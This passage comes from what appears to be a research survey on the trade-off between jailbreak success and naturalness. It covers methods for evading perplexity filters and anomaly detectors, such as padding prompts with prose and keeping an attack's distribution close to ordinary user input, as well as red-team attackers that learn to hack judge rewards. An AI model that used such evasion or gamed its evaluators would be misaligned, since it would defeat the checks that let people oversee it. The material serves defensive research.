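The penalty also affects ordinary writing. A 50-token message that uses "the" three times gets a penalty of about $0.06\,C$ for that word. A 300-token message that uses it sixteen times gets about $0.19\,C$, although neither message is oddly repetitive. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge this problem and suggest correcting for how common each word normally is.

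Text could also be fluent in each part but incoherent as a whole. When the search started from a long string of random tokens, it produced patches of English, French and Japanese. Within a patch, each token was likely given its neighbours, so only the few tokens at the boundaries incurred a large penalty. Starting from an empty string or a human-written prompt avoided this.

The best-known result in *FLRT* is a 96% attack success rate on 520 harmful tasks against Llama-2-7B, with a separate search for each task and an average perplexity of 32.9. This result uses neither change to the score. Thompson and Sklar say these attacks often repeat tokens, so the result is weak evidence that natural-looking attacks succeed this often.

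They used both changes in another experiment to look for a single prompt that works on many tasks and three models at once. They tested the prompt on tasks not used in the search, and the success rate here is the share of those tasks on which GPT-4o judged that the target complied.

| Model | Part of the search | Attack success rate | Perplexity of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 90% | 124 |
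| Phi-3-mini | Yes | 88% | 123 |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 90% | 106 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 3% | 242 |

The prompt had about twice the perplexity under the model left out of the search. Some of this gap may arise because models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token. But the gap would also be expected if the search had exploited quirks shared by the three models it used. The prompt contains a long, dreamlike passage that Thompson and Sklar could not explain. Cutting most of it lowered the success rate against Llama-2-7B from 90% to 76%, so some of the strangeness helped the attack. They conclude that fluency as people judge it remains a difficult objective and needs better proxies.

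### The Purple Problem

An attacker can also lower a prompt's perplexity by changing the text around the attack. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) gave language models a simple rule, never to output the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether a reply breaks this rule, so the experiment tests only how well a defence enforces it.

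Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models to follow the rule and added a filter that blocks inputs with high perplexity. Against suffixes from an ordinary token search, this defence always stopped the models from producing the word. They then put a repeated passage of everyday prose before the attack, which lowered the input's average perplexity. With this change, the defence succeeded on only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of prompts for the three models.

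The adapted attacks had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, and almost all of them scored below every prompt without an adversarial suffix. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack, but their results support only the narrower claim that a filter with just an upper limit on perplexity fails. A lower limit, which they did not test, would have separated the attacks from the natural prompts almost perfectly.

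### Flagging text that is too predictable

A two-sided filter would accept only inputs with perplexity in a normal range. It would stop the attacks in the Purple Problem and many that rely on heavy repetition. The filter could also check how predictability changes within a text. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) shows that human stories use low-probability words throughout, while generated text that falls into a loop becomes steadily more predictable. A long stretch without low-probability words is therefore a warning sign, and average perplexity can miss it.

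The benefit would probably shrink once attackers knew about the lower limit. Kim and colleagues' attacks overshot the normal range because nothing penalized overshooting, and nothing in their results suggests that the range is hard to hit. A windowed filter, which scores short stretches of text separately, deals with padding more directly because the ordinary prose doesn't dilute the suffix's score. Jain and colleagues tested one with windows of ten tokens, but Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that there may be no single threshold and window size that suit all topics.

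Neither kind of filter addresses attacks that are fluent throughout. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a high-perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, 346 of which succeeded. The filter's perplexity check flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Adding a minimum perplexity limit would catch only attempts that are more predictable than normal messages.

A lower limit would also reject text from harmless users. Software licences, famous poems, form letters, server logs and tables with nearly identical rows are all highly predictable. Hardy and colleagues' comparison showed that text written by language models is too, and people often paste such text into chatbots for editing. The limit would have to be very low to allow it.

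Such errors add to those at the upper limit, because no input can be both too predictable and too surprising. Jain and colleagues' filter already flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, averaged over several models. Suppose a lower limit flags another 2% of harmless inputs and catches 90% of padded attacks, and 100 of every million inputs are such attacks. The lower limit would then flag about 20,000 harmless inputs per million and catch 90 attacks, which is more than 200 harmless inputs flagged for each attack caught. With these numbers, the filter is better suited to selecting inputs for a slower check than to blocking them.

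### Gibberish that reward models rate highly

Research on reward models gives some reason to doubt that a language-model judge is safer than perplexity, even though the judge can follow an instruction to give nonsense a low score. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences to score how good a reply is, then use its scores to train chatbots.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that a reward model scores highly. A fixed mapping replaced the attacker's tokens with others before the reward model received them, so even a fluent answer arrived as gibberish. The attacker learned from the scores which gibberish scored highly.

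The table shows results for the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The two trained attackers used different mappings.

| Source of replies | Mean score | Replies scored above GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained attacker, mapping between two vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained attacker, random mapping | +43.78 | 100% |

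The reward model scored random gibberish correctly, so a tester who tried only random strings would have found nothing wrong. With the random mapping, the attacker's replies averaged −18.15 before training. With the other mapping, replies with the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30, but those cut to 1,792 tokens scored only about +7, so a tester who checked only shortened replies would also have missed the problem.

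These results are only indirect evidence about coherence judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge is also a large language model, and it too may make rare errors that an attacker can find through training. But it follows a written rubric with a fixed scale, whereas a reward model gives an open-ended score without written criteria. Zhang and colleagues also forced the search away from natural language and switched off the KL penalty.

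A KL penalty makes the attacker much less likely to produce this kind of gibberish. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy makes no text more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the starting model did. For $\beta=0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so a string that the starting model would write once in $10^{24}$ attempts would still almost never appear. For $\beta=0.001$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to constrain the attacker in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 but also rescale their rewards, so the exact limit doesn't apply to their attacker.

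With a strong KL penalty, the more likely problem is that the judge overrates readable text. Sometimes the rubric itself allows this. *SilentStriker* (2025), a paper on damaging models by flipping bits in memory, uses GPT to grade the naturalness of the damaged model's output, with instructions to be lenient and ignore coherence. Meaningless text can score 60 to 80 out of 100 if it contains recognizable words. An attacker trained on this rubric could earn most of the available reward with such text, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

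### Predicting which loophole training will find

A judge may have many loopholes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a model would exploit first during training. They trained a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, using language models to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. These judges sometimes accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single bracket or a claim to be correct.

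Their prediction uses a quantity called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of replies per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting model's replies that use a given trick, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the trick earns per step. With 256 replies per step, a trick the model uses 4% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. A trick the model uses 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Training should find the more common trick first, although the rarer one exploits a worse flaw in the judge.

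Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether training would exploit that judge. On hard problems, training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

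Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one trick, and in each the attacker still learned to exploit another. Two of these runs blocked the trick that had originally come first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps out of 300. A different trick could also replace the first one later in training if the judge accepted it more often.

Attackers exploited the naturalness score only on hard problems. Most replies to these problems fail, so under GRPO an accepted trick receives an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

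A pretrained attacker already earns the reward for coherence easily, so it gains little from a trick that only raises that reward. It is therefore more likely to exploit the judge that scores attack success than the one that scores coherence. The risk to the coherence judge would increase if successful attacks tended to be odd, because a phrase that makes odd text look coherent could then earn both rewards.

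Lyu and colleagues tested one model with 1.5 billion parameters, using judges of mathematical answers and no KL penalty. The starting model used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 replies, too rarely for training to find them, so they taught it to use them more often. Their numbers may not apply to coherence judges, but their method could. Before training, a designer could sample the attacker, list the kinds of strange text it already writes, and check how often the judge gives each a high grade.

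### Why some training runs avoid reward hacking

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports no significant reward hacking in its main experiments, which trained Qwen3-8B to pursue fifteen adversarial goals, such as getting the target to produce insults or software licence keys. On these goals, the success rate over all test attacks rose from 34% before training to 85% after. On six new goals, judged by a different set of detectors, it rose from 21% to 29%.

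The same study found reward hacking in a pilot with one goal at a time. The detector for malicious code checked only whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script. Some attackers also copied an example attack from their instructions. In the main experiments, a language model judged each goal using a separate list of five questions, so the same vague request was much less likely to satisfy all of them. The study attributes the improvement to these varied judges and the attacker's detailed instructions.

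Exposure is a compatible explanation. A model whose instructions contain a successful example is likely to copy it, and a simple detector accepts the copy every time, so exposure is high. An instruction-tuned model with detailed instructions but no example rarely writes gibberish or an empty trick. The KL penalty probably did not make the difference, because its weight was only 0.001.

The result provides little evidence about naturalness scores, because the reward had no naturalness term to exploit. The check for hacking consisted of reading samples, and each experiment was run once. For the original goals, the test used the same lists of questions as training, so an attack that exploited one of those questions would count as a success. The gain was smaller on new goals, which could reflect some hidden exploitation or just harder goals.

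In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw clearer hacking with a weaker attacker based on GPT-2. It had to make GPT-3 produce false statements, as judged by a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The classifier rated 95% of the replies false, but most of them described violent events and made no claim that could be true or false. Casper and colleagues then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, with "neither" as a third option. With a classifier trained on those labels, the attacker drew out statements on political topics that often attract misinformation. A naturalness judge might likewise need labels for text that is neither normal nor obvious gibberish.

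The two studies also had different results with diversity rewards. Casper and colleagues needed one to prevent collapse. Without it, one attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of two common words, none of which drew a toxic reply. In another experiment, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. In the general-purpose study, one run with a diversity reward improved on the new goals, but another collapsed to a very low success rate, which the researchers say they can't explain.

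The difference may be partly due to how each study measured diversity. Casper and colleagues compared prompts within the same batch, so an attacker that repeated itself lost reward. The general-purpose study compared each attack with a fixed set written before training, so an attacker could repeat one unusual text and keep the full diversity reward. Any harmless text on an unrelated topic would also be far from the reference attacks, and the diversity reward counted as much as success. The collapse might therefore be another case of an attacker learning to collect an easy reward instead of a rare one. The attacker in RL-Hammer, a system for prompt injection, also exploited rewards for diversity.

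The attackers' different starting points matter too. Casper and colleagues' attacker had little except the diversity reward to make its prompts vary, while the general-purpose attacker received a different goal, example and disguise in each of 36,220 instructions. The diversity reward therefore had less to add to the general-purpose attacker and could still do harm. However, an attacker might need other protection besides varied instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an attacker trained against specific defences raised its score through repetition without showing a real weakness.

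### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator can start by rescoring the attacks with a model that had no part in training. *GASP* (2024), which presents a method for generating jailbreak suffixes, does this with several models and reports that perplexity stays low. The same check can also expose a problem, as Thompson and Sklar's result for Llama-3-8B shows. The evaluator should also score ordinary user messages with each model, because one model may assign higher perplexity to all text.

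The held-out scorer should be a different kind of scorer from the one used in training. A second language model will also give low perplexity to repeated text, so it can't rule out that the attacker is exploiting repetition. Counting repeated phrases would be a better check on a perplexity score, and perplexity would be a useful check on a coherence judge.

Human ratings are the most direct test of naturalness, but they are too slow and expensive to collect at every training step. *How Toxic Can You Get?* surveyed 81 people, who found its generated prompts about as fluent as human-validated ones and more fluent than those from two jailbreak methods. *EMPRA* (2024), which attacks search-ranking models, had two people rate its texts for fluency and for how easily they would pass unnoticed. It reports the agreement between the two raters and the texts' perplexity under GPT-2.

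The question put to raters should match the purpose of the test. Fluency ratings would not reveal that an attacker asks about invisibility in most of its questions. To catch this, raters could read an unlabeled mix of attacks and real user messages and judge whether each came from a user. They should rate successful attacks separately, since attacks that exploit the naturalness score are most likely to be among them. Small samples can also miss rare failures. If none of 100 randomly chosen attacks is nonsense, the true share could still be about 3%.

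Plotting the proxy against an independent measure during training can show when exploitation begins. Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier work finding that the true quality of a model's output falls predictably as optimization moves the model further from its starting point. Suppose the coherence judge's average grade rises from 7 to 9 between steps 100 and 300, while the share of attacks that people consider natural falls from 80% to 50%. The attacker earned the extra reward by exploiting the judge.

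The designer could then go back to the attacker from step 100. Choosing a checkpoint this way makes the human ratings part of the optimization, so the final estimate of naturalness should come from new attacks rated by different people.

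## The trade-off as a limit on statistical detectability

An attacker can exploit a naturalness score because the score only approximates what users send. But even a defender who knew exactly how often users send every possible text would miss some attacks, because an attacker can choose texts that ordinary users also send. Such an attacker would stand out only by sending some of those texts too often, so naturalness in this sense is a property of the attacker's whole distribution of inputs. The KL divergence between that distribution and that of ordinary users limits how well any detector can work.

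Much of the theory comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) starts from a standard puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape while a warden reads all their messages and has to decide whether each one contains a hidden message. Cachin treats the warden's decision as a statistical test between two distributions. The same mathematics applies to a detector that has to tell an attacker's inputs from those of ordinary users.

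### The likelihood-ratio test

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary user sends the text $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the attacker sends it. The likelihood-ratio test computes

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers the detection rate, which is the share of the attacker's inputs that the detector flags. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

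For example, suppose users send 1,000 different messages equally often, and the target fails on ten of them. An attacker picks one of those ten half the time and one of the other 990 the rest of the time. The attacker sends each failing message 5% of the time and users send it 0.1% of the time, a ratio of 50. For the other messages, the ratio is about 0.5. A detector that flags messages with a ratio above 1 catches 50% of the attacker's messages and wrongly flags 1% of users' messages.

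According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), when both kinds of error matter equally, the best detector's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 minus the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of $|p(x)-p_0(x)|$ over all texts. In the example, the distance is 0.49, and the error rates of 1% and 50% add up to 0.51.

### A bound on every detector

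Sorting inputs into categories can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Every detector sorts inputs into two categories, flagged and passed. If it flags a share $t$ of the attacker's inputs and a share $f$ of ordinary inputs, then

$$t\ln\frac{t}{f} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-f} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

This limit holds whether the detector is a perplexity filter, a language-model judge or a person. If the divergence is 0.14 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms), a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 10% of the attacker's inputs. At 1.6 nats the limit rises to 50%, which the detector in the example reaches.

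Cachin derives a related bound with the distributions in the reverse order. A detector that never flags an ordinary input must miss at least a fraction $e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|p)}$ of the attacker's inputs, which is about 90% when the divergence is 0.1 nats. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and every detector flags both kinds of input at the same rate.

A small divergence therefore guarantees poor detection, but detection can also be poor when the divergence is large, because a real detector has access to neither $p$ nor $p_0$.

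### Evidence from repeated inputs

A detector that sees several independent inputs from one sender can add up their log-ratios and run the sequential test described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. On average, each input raises the total by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$ if the sender is the attacker and lowers it by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p)$ if the sender is an ordinary user. With an upper threshold of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9, the detector wrongly flags at most one ordinary sender in 1,000.

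Suppose the attacker in the example sends the failing messages only 10% of the time. Each failing message adds 2.3 to the total, and each of the others subtracts about 0.1, for an average gain of 0.14 per message. The detector needs roughly 50 to 60 messages to flag this attacker, and five or six of them will have made the target fail.

The calculation assumes that the detector knows which inputs came from the same sender. If this attacker's inputs make up 1% of a pool that the detector can't separate by sender, the pool differs from ordinary use by only 0.00004 nats per input. The detector would then need about 170,000 inputs, including 1,700 from the attacker.

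By Stein's lemma, the best achievable miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate falls roughly as $e^{-n D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|p)}$ after $n$ inputs. If the divergence is fixed above zero, a detector can therefore catch any attacker that keeps going long enough. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* makes a related criticism of Cachin's less strict definitions of security, under which the warden's error probability can tend to zero.

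An attacker can stay hidden over a long run only by giving up nearly all of its extra successes. Suppose it sends 10,000 inputs and keeps the total divergence to 0.1 nats, so that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has at most an 8% chance of catching it. If ordinary use makes the target fail 1% of the time, 10,000 ordinary inputs would cause about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about ten, and the attacker could add only four or five more.

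### The ideal front

Whether the target fails also sorts inputs into two categories, so the same bound applies to the attacker's success. Suppose the target always responds to a given input in the same way. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary inputs that make it fail and $s$ the attacker's success rate, here the share of the attacker's inputs that make it fail. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0) \;\ge\; s\ln\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

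The attacker can reach this minimum exactly by multiplying the probability of every failing input by $s/q$ and that of every other input by $(1-s)/(1-q)$, which preserves the relative frequencies within each group. The log-ratio is then $\ln(s/q)$ for a share $s$ of its inputs and $\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}$ for the rest, and averaging over its inputs gives the right-hand side.

The points that meet the bound form an ideal Pareto front when naturalness is measured by KL divergence. The table gives the minimum divergence, in nats, for three natural failure rates.

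| Attack success rate | $q = 1\%$ | $q = 0.1\%$ | $q = 0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

An attacker on this front knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and can find the ones that cause failures. Real attackers will usually have to diverge further from that distribution to achieve the same success rate.

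On the front, the likelihood ratio depends only on whether the target fails. A defender who can recognize failures from the target's replies could therefore detect adversaries as well by counting the failures each sender causes as by any analysis of the text. Counting requires knowing $q$ but not the full distribution of user messages.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same front, at least in theory. Suppose the attacker earns a reward $r(x)$ for each input and pays a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for diverging from $p_0$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best distribution is

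$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rewrites the objective as $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The attacker can't change $\beta \ln Z$, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when $p = p^*$.

If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this formula raises the probability of all failing inputs by the same factor, just as the ideal attacker does. The success rate is then

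$$s = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

For $q = 1\%$, a penalty weight of 1 gives a success rate of 2.7%, a weight of 0.5 gives 6.9%, a weight of 0.25 gives 36% and a weight of 0.1 gives 99.6%. Each additional percentage point of success requires more divergence than the last, so the front is convex, and a weighted sum can reach each point short of 100% success with some penalty weight.

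As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes a filter that removes every input on which the target succeeds and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. Korbak and colleagues describe such a filter for a chatbot that must never curse. The simplest way to sample from it is to generate text and discard whatever breaks the rule. A tester can likewise build an attacker without training by sampling ordinary inputs and keeping those that make the target fail. When $q = 1\%$, this takes about 100 samples per attack. The resulting attacker always succeeds, and its divergence of 4.6 nats is the lowest possible at that success rate.

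Korbak and colleagues recommend distinguishing two reasons a trained attacker can miss the front. The designer may have specified the wrong distribution, for example by using the attacker's starting model in place of real users. Or the distribution may be right, but training may not bring the attacker close to it.

### Rarer natural failures

When a developer makes failures rarer on ordinary inputs, an attacker must become more detectable to keep the same success rate $s$. Each tenfold reduction in the ordinary failure rate $q$ adds about $2.3\,s$ nats, or 1.15 nats at a success rate of 50%.

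The effect is logarithmic, though, so it is smaller than the reduction in failures. If the attacker has to stay within 0.5 nats, its highest possible success rate is 22% when $q$ is 1%, 13% when $q$ is 0.1% and 9% when $q$ is 0.01%. Reducing failures for ordinary users a hundredfold therefore cuts the attacker's maximum success rate by a little over half.

Only failures on texts that users send count towards $q$. Training a target to resist strings of random tokens may stop real attacks, but it doesn't move the ideal front if no user sends such strings. If the developer reduced $q$ to zero, every successful attack would be a text that no user sends, and an ideal detector could flag all of them without false positives.

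### What a perplexity test misses

A perplexity test can fail completely against an attacker that a likelihood-ratio test would catch. If the 1,000 equally common messages in the earlier example all have the same length, they also have the same perplexity under a perfect model of users. An attacker that sends only the ten failing messages has a divergence of 4.6 nats, and the likelihood-ratio test catches every one of its inputs with a false-positive rate of 1%. The perplexity test can't tell the messages apart, so it flags the attacker exactly as often as it flags users.

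If training for reward alone made the attacker produce only one of the ten messages, the divergence would rise to 6.9 nats, but the perplexity would stay the same.

The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained most aggressively was probably far from the ideal front. Raising the success rate from 3.7% to 42.3% requires a divergence of only about 0.7 nats from their untrained model, taken here as the standard for ordinary questions. But the attacker used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions. If one in 10,000 of the untrained model's questions contained that word, which is only a guess, the divergence was at least 6.7 nats.

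### Illusory attacks on control agents

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, train adversaries under an explicit limit on detectability. Their targets, which they call victims, are agents that control simulated machines. The adversary changes what the victim observes in order to lower its reward, subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{unattacked}\,\|\,\text{attacked}) \le \epsilon$$

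The two distributions cover everything the victim sees and does during an episode. The adversary is trained with reinforcement learning, and a multiplier adjusts the weight on the constraint.

In a one-step example of the limit, the environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the right action depends on the state. Franzmeyer and colleagues give returns that are consistent with a payoff of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action.

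| Adversary | What the victim observes | Share of episodes that appear to be A | Victim's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The true state | 1/3 | 1 |
| Unconstrained | Always the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Undetectable | B whenever the state is A; A or B equally often when it is B | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Without an attack, the victim earns $\frac13\times 2 + \frac23\times\frac12 = 1$. The unconstrained adversary reduces this to zero, but the victim now appears to start in A twice as often as it should. By the usual formula, the divergence is $\frac13\ln 2$, or 0.23 nats, so a sequential test with a threshold of 6.9 would take about 30 episodes to notice. (Franzmeyer and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.11 for this adversary, which doesn't match the calculation.)

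The undetectable adversary shows the victim A and B at their normal frequencies. In a third of episodes the victim sees B when the state is A, and in another third it sees A when the state is B. In the remaining third it sees B correctly and earns 1/2, so its average over all episodes is 1/6. No test of the observations can reveal this adversary, however many episodes the victim records.

In this example, the adversary can do much more damage by becoming slightly more detectable. If it shows A in three-quarters of the episodes that start in B, the victim's return halves to 1/12 at a divergence of only 0.06 nats, about a quarter of the unconstrained adversary's divergence.

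The undetectable adversary does harm at zero divergence, which is impossible on the ideal front for text because there the target's failure depends only on the input, which the detector also sees. In the control example, failure also depends on the true state, which neither the victim nor the detector can see. The adversary breaks the link between the state and the observation without changing how often each observation occurs. A web page that gives a false but ordinary opening time could mislead an AI agent in a similar way.

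### Results in four simulated environments

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their method in four standard environments. The victim balances a pole on a cart in CartPole, holds a pendulum upright in Pendulum, and moves a simulated body forward in Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared their method mainly with SA-MDP, an earlier type of learned adversary that limits the size of each change to the observations but not how detectable the change is.

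The victim had an anomaly detector trained on unattacked episodes. A decision rule summed the detector's scores over time, and the researchers set it to flag 3% of unattacked episodes. The table shows the victim's average reward, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. SA-MDP and the learned illusory adversary had the same limit on the size of their changes.

| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
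|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The perfect illusory attack involves no learning. The adversary shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position and simulates how the system would respond from there to each of the victim's actions. The victim sees an entirely normal episode while the real system does something else. The attack requires a symmetric distribution of starting positions, an accurate simulator and complete control over the observations. It did great damage in three environments but much less in Hopper.

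SA-MDP did the most damage in every environment, but the detector caught it almost every time. Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculated detection-adjusted scores, in which the adversary gets no credit for flagged episodes. After the adjustment, SA-MDP scored close to zero and the learned illusory attacks had the highest average. In Hopper, SA-MDP lowered the reward by about 1,720 but escaped detection in only 4.4% of episodes. Its adjusted score would be about 76 per episode if the flagged episodes were typical, compared with about 1,200 for the learned illusory attack.

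These scores depend on what happens after detection. An adversary that needs to succeed only once, before anyone can react, might still prefer SA-MDP.

The experiments are better evidence about evading one detector than about the KL limit. The researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ to the detector's sensitivity in each environment. In training, they replaced the divergence with the squared difference between each observation and the simulator's prediction from the previous observation and action. The detector flagged none of the HalfCheetah attacks but flagged 3.1% of unattacked episodes. The attacks may have looked more regular than normal behaviour, like the padded prompts in the Purple Problem, and a two-sided test might have caught them.

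Ten graduate-level students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an unattacked introductory video. They marked 34% of unattacked videos as different, 81% of those with SA-MDP attacks and 32% of those with learned illusory attacks. They also marked as different 83% of videos with minimum-norm perturbation attacks, another earlier method, which the researchers used only in CartPole.

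The students therefore did no better than chance at detecting illusory attacks. But they saw only short videos, 100 frames for Pendulum and ten for CartPole, and evidence that is invisible in ten frames may add up over a longer recording. The study was also too small to rule out a modest ability to notice the attacks.

### Direction, estimation and unknown user text

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so values from different papers may not be comparable. KL penalties for language-model attackers usually use the divergence of the attacker's text from ordinary text, while both Cachin and Franzmeyer et al. use the divergence of ordinary behaviour from attacked behaviour. At $q = 1\%$, a success rate of 50% requires at least 1.6 nats by the first measure and 0.64 by the second.

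The two measures can also disagree about which attackers are acceptable. Suppose an attacker imitates ordinary users perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise sends a string that no user would ever send. Its divergence from ordinary text is infinite, so a KL penalty would rule it out. With the two distributions in the order that Franzmeyer and colleagues use, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. A detector would catch just 1% of the attacker's inputs, but over 100 inputs it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

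Estimating the divergence is difficult when each observation has many dimensions. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate an upper bound from single samples, and warn that density estimates converge more slowly in higher dimensions. A language-model attacker is easier to compare with its starting model, because both models can compute the probability of any text. But samples can still miss rare strings that contribute a lot to the divergence. For example, if the attacker writes a certain string 1% of the time and the log-ratio for that string is 200, the string adds 2 nats to the divergence, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 samples.

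The larger problem is that nobody knows the true distribution of user text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that hiding messages efficiently requires some assumptions about the source of ordinary text. In Cachin's example of a wrong assumption, an encrypted message that looks like random bits would be perfectly hidden if ordinary messages were random bits too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

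A language model usually stands in for real user text, and its errors affect both attacker and defender. An attacker with zero divergence from its starting model still writes like a model, and a defender with a large sample of real messages might notice. The defender's sample also goes out of date. Cachin allows for outside events, such as news or local weather, by making both distributions depend on them. A detector without that information could mistake a rush of questions about a storm for an attack.

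## Measured trade-off curves for language-model attackers

Real attackers fall short of the ideal front, so researchers have to measure how much less often attacks succeed when they must look more natural. We can express this loss as percentage points of attack success per unit of naturalness. Studies score naturalness in different ways, so their figures are seldom directly comparable.

### Synonym attacks on text classifiers

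Some of the earliest measurements come from attacks on classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two search methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes, and neither trains an attacker model. Their designers intended the altered texts to keep the original meaning, stay grammatical and not look suspicious.

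The altered texts often fell short of this. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. People told original review sentences apart from TextFooler-altered ones with 69.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

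Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits to match human judgement. TextFooler had accepted a substitute word if its embedding (a numerical representation of meaning) had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's. Based on human ratings, they raised this minimum to 0.9 and set a minimum of 0.98 for the similarity of whole sentences. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The attack success rate here is the share of attacked texts for which the search found an acceptable change that fooled the classifier.

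| Dataset | Success with original limits | Success with tightened limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task with more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 points. Average meaning ratings on the three review datasets rose to about 4, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%.

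Some of this fall reflects inflated original success rates rather than the effect of requiring naturalness. In one of TextFooler's successes, a "riveting" film became a "baffling" one, and a classifier that changes its answer after such a swap may well be right. The tightened limits remove such false successes along with real ones, and the figures don't show how much of the fall comes from each.

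The loss in attack success also depended heavily on which aspect of naturalness the limits protected. On the MR dataset, dropping the word-similarity limit raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping the sentence-similarity limit instead raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Measuring naturalness by grammar alone would therefore have suggested that preserving it barely reduces attack success.

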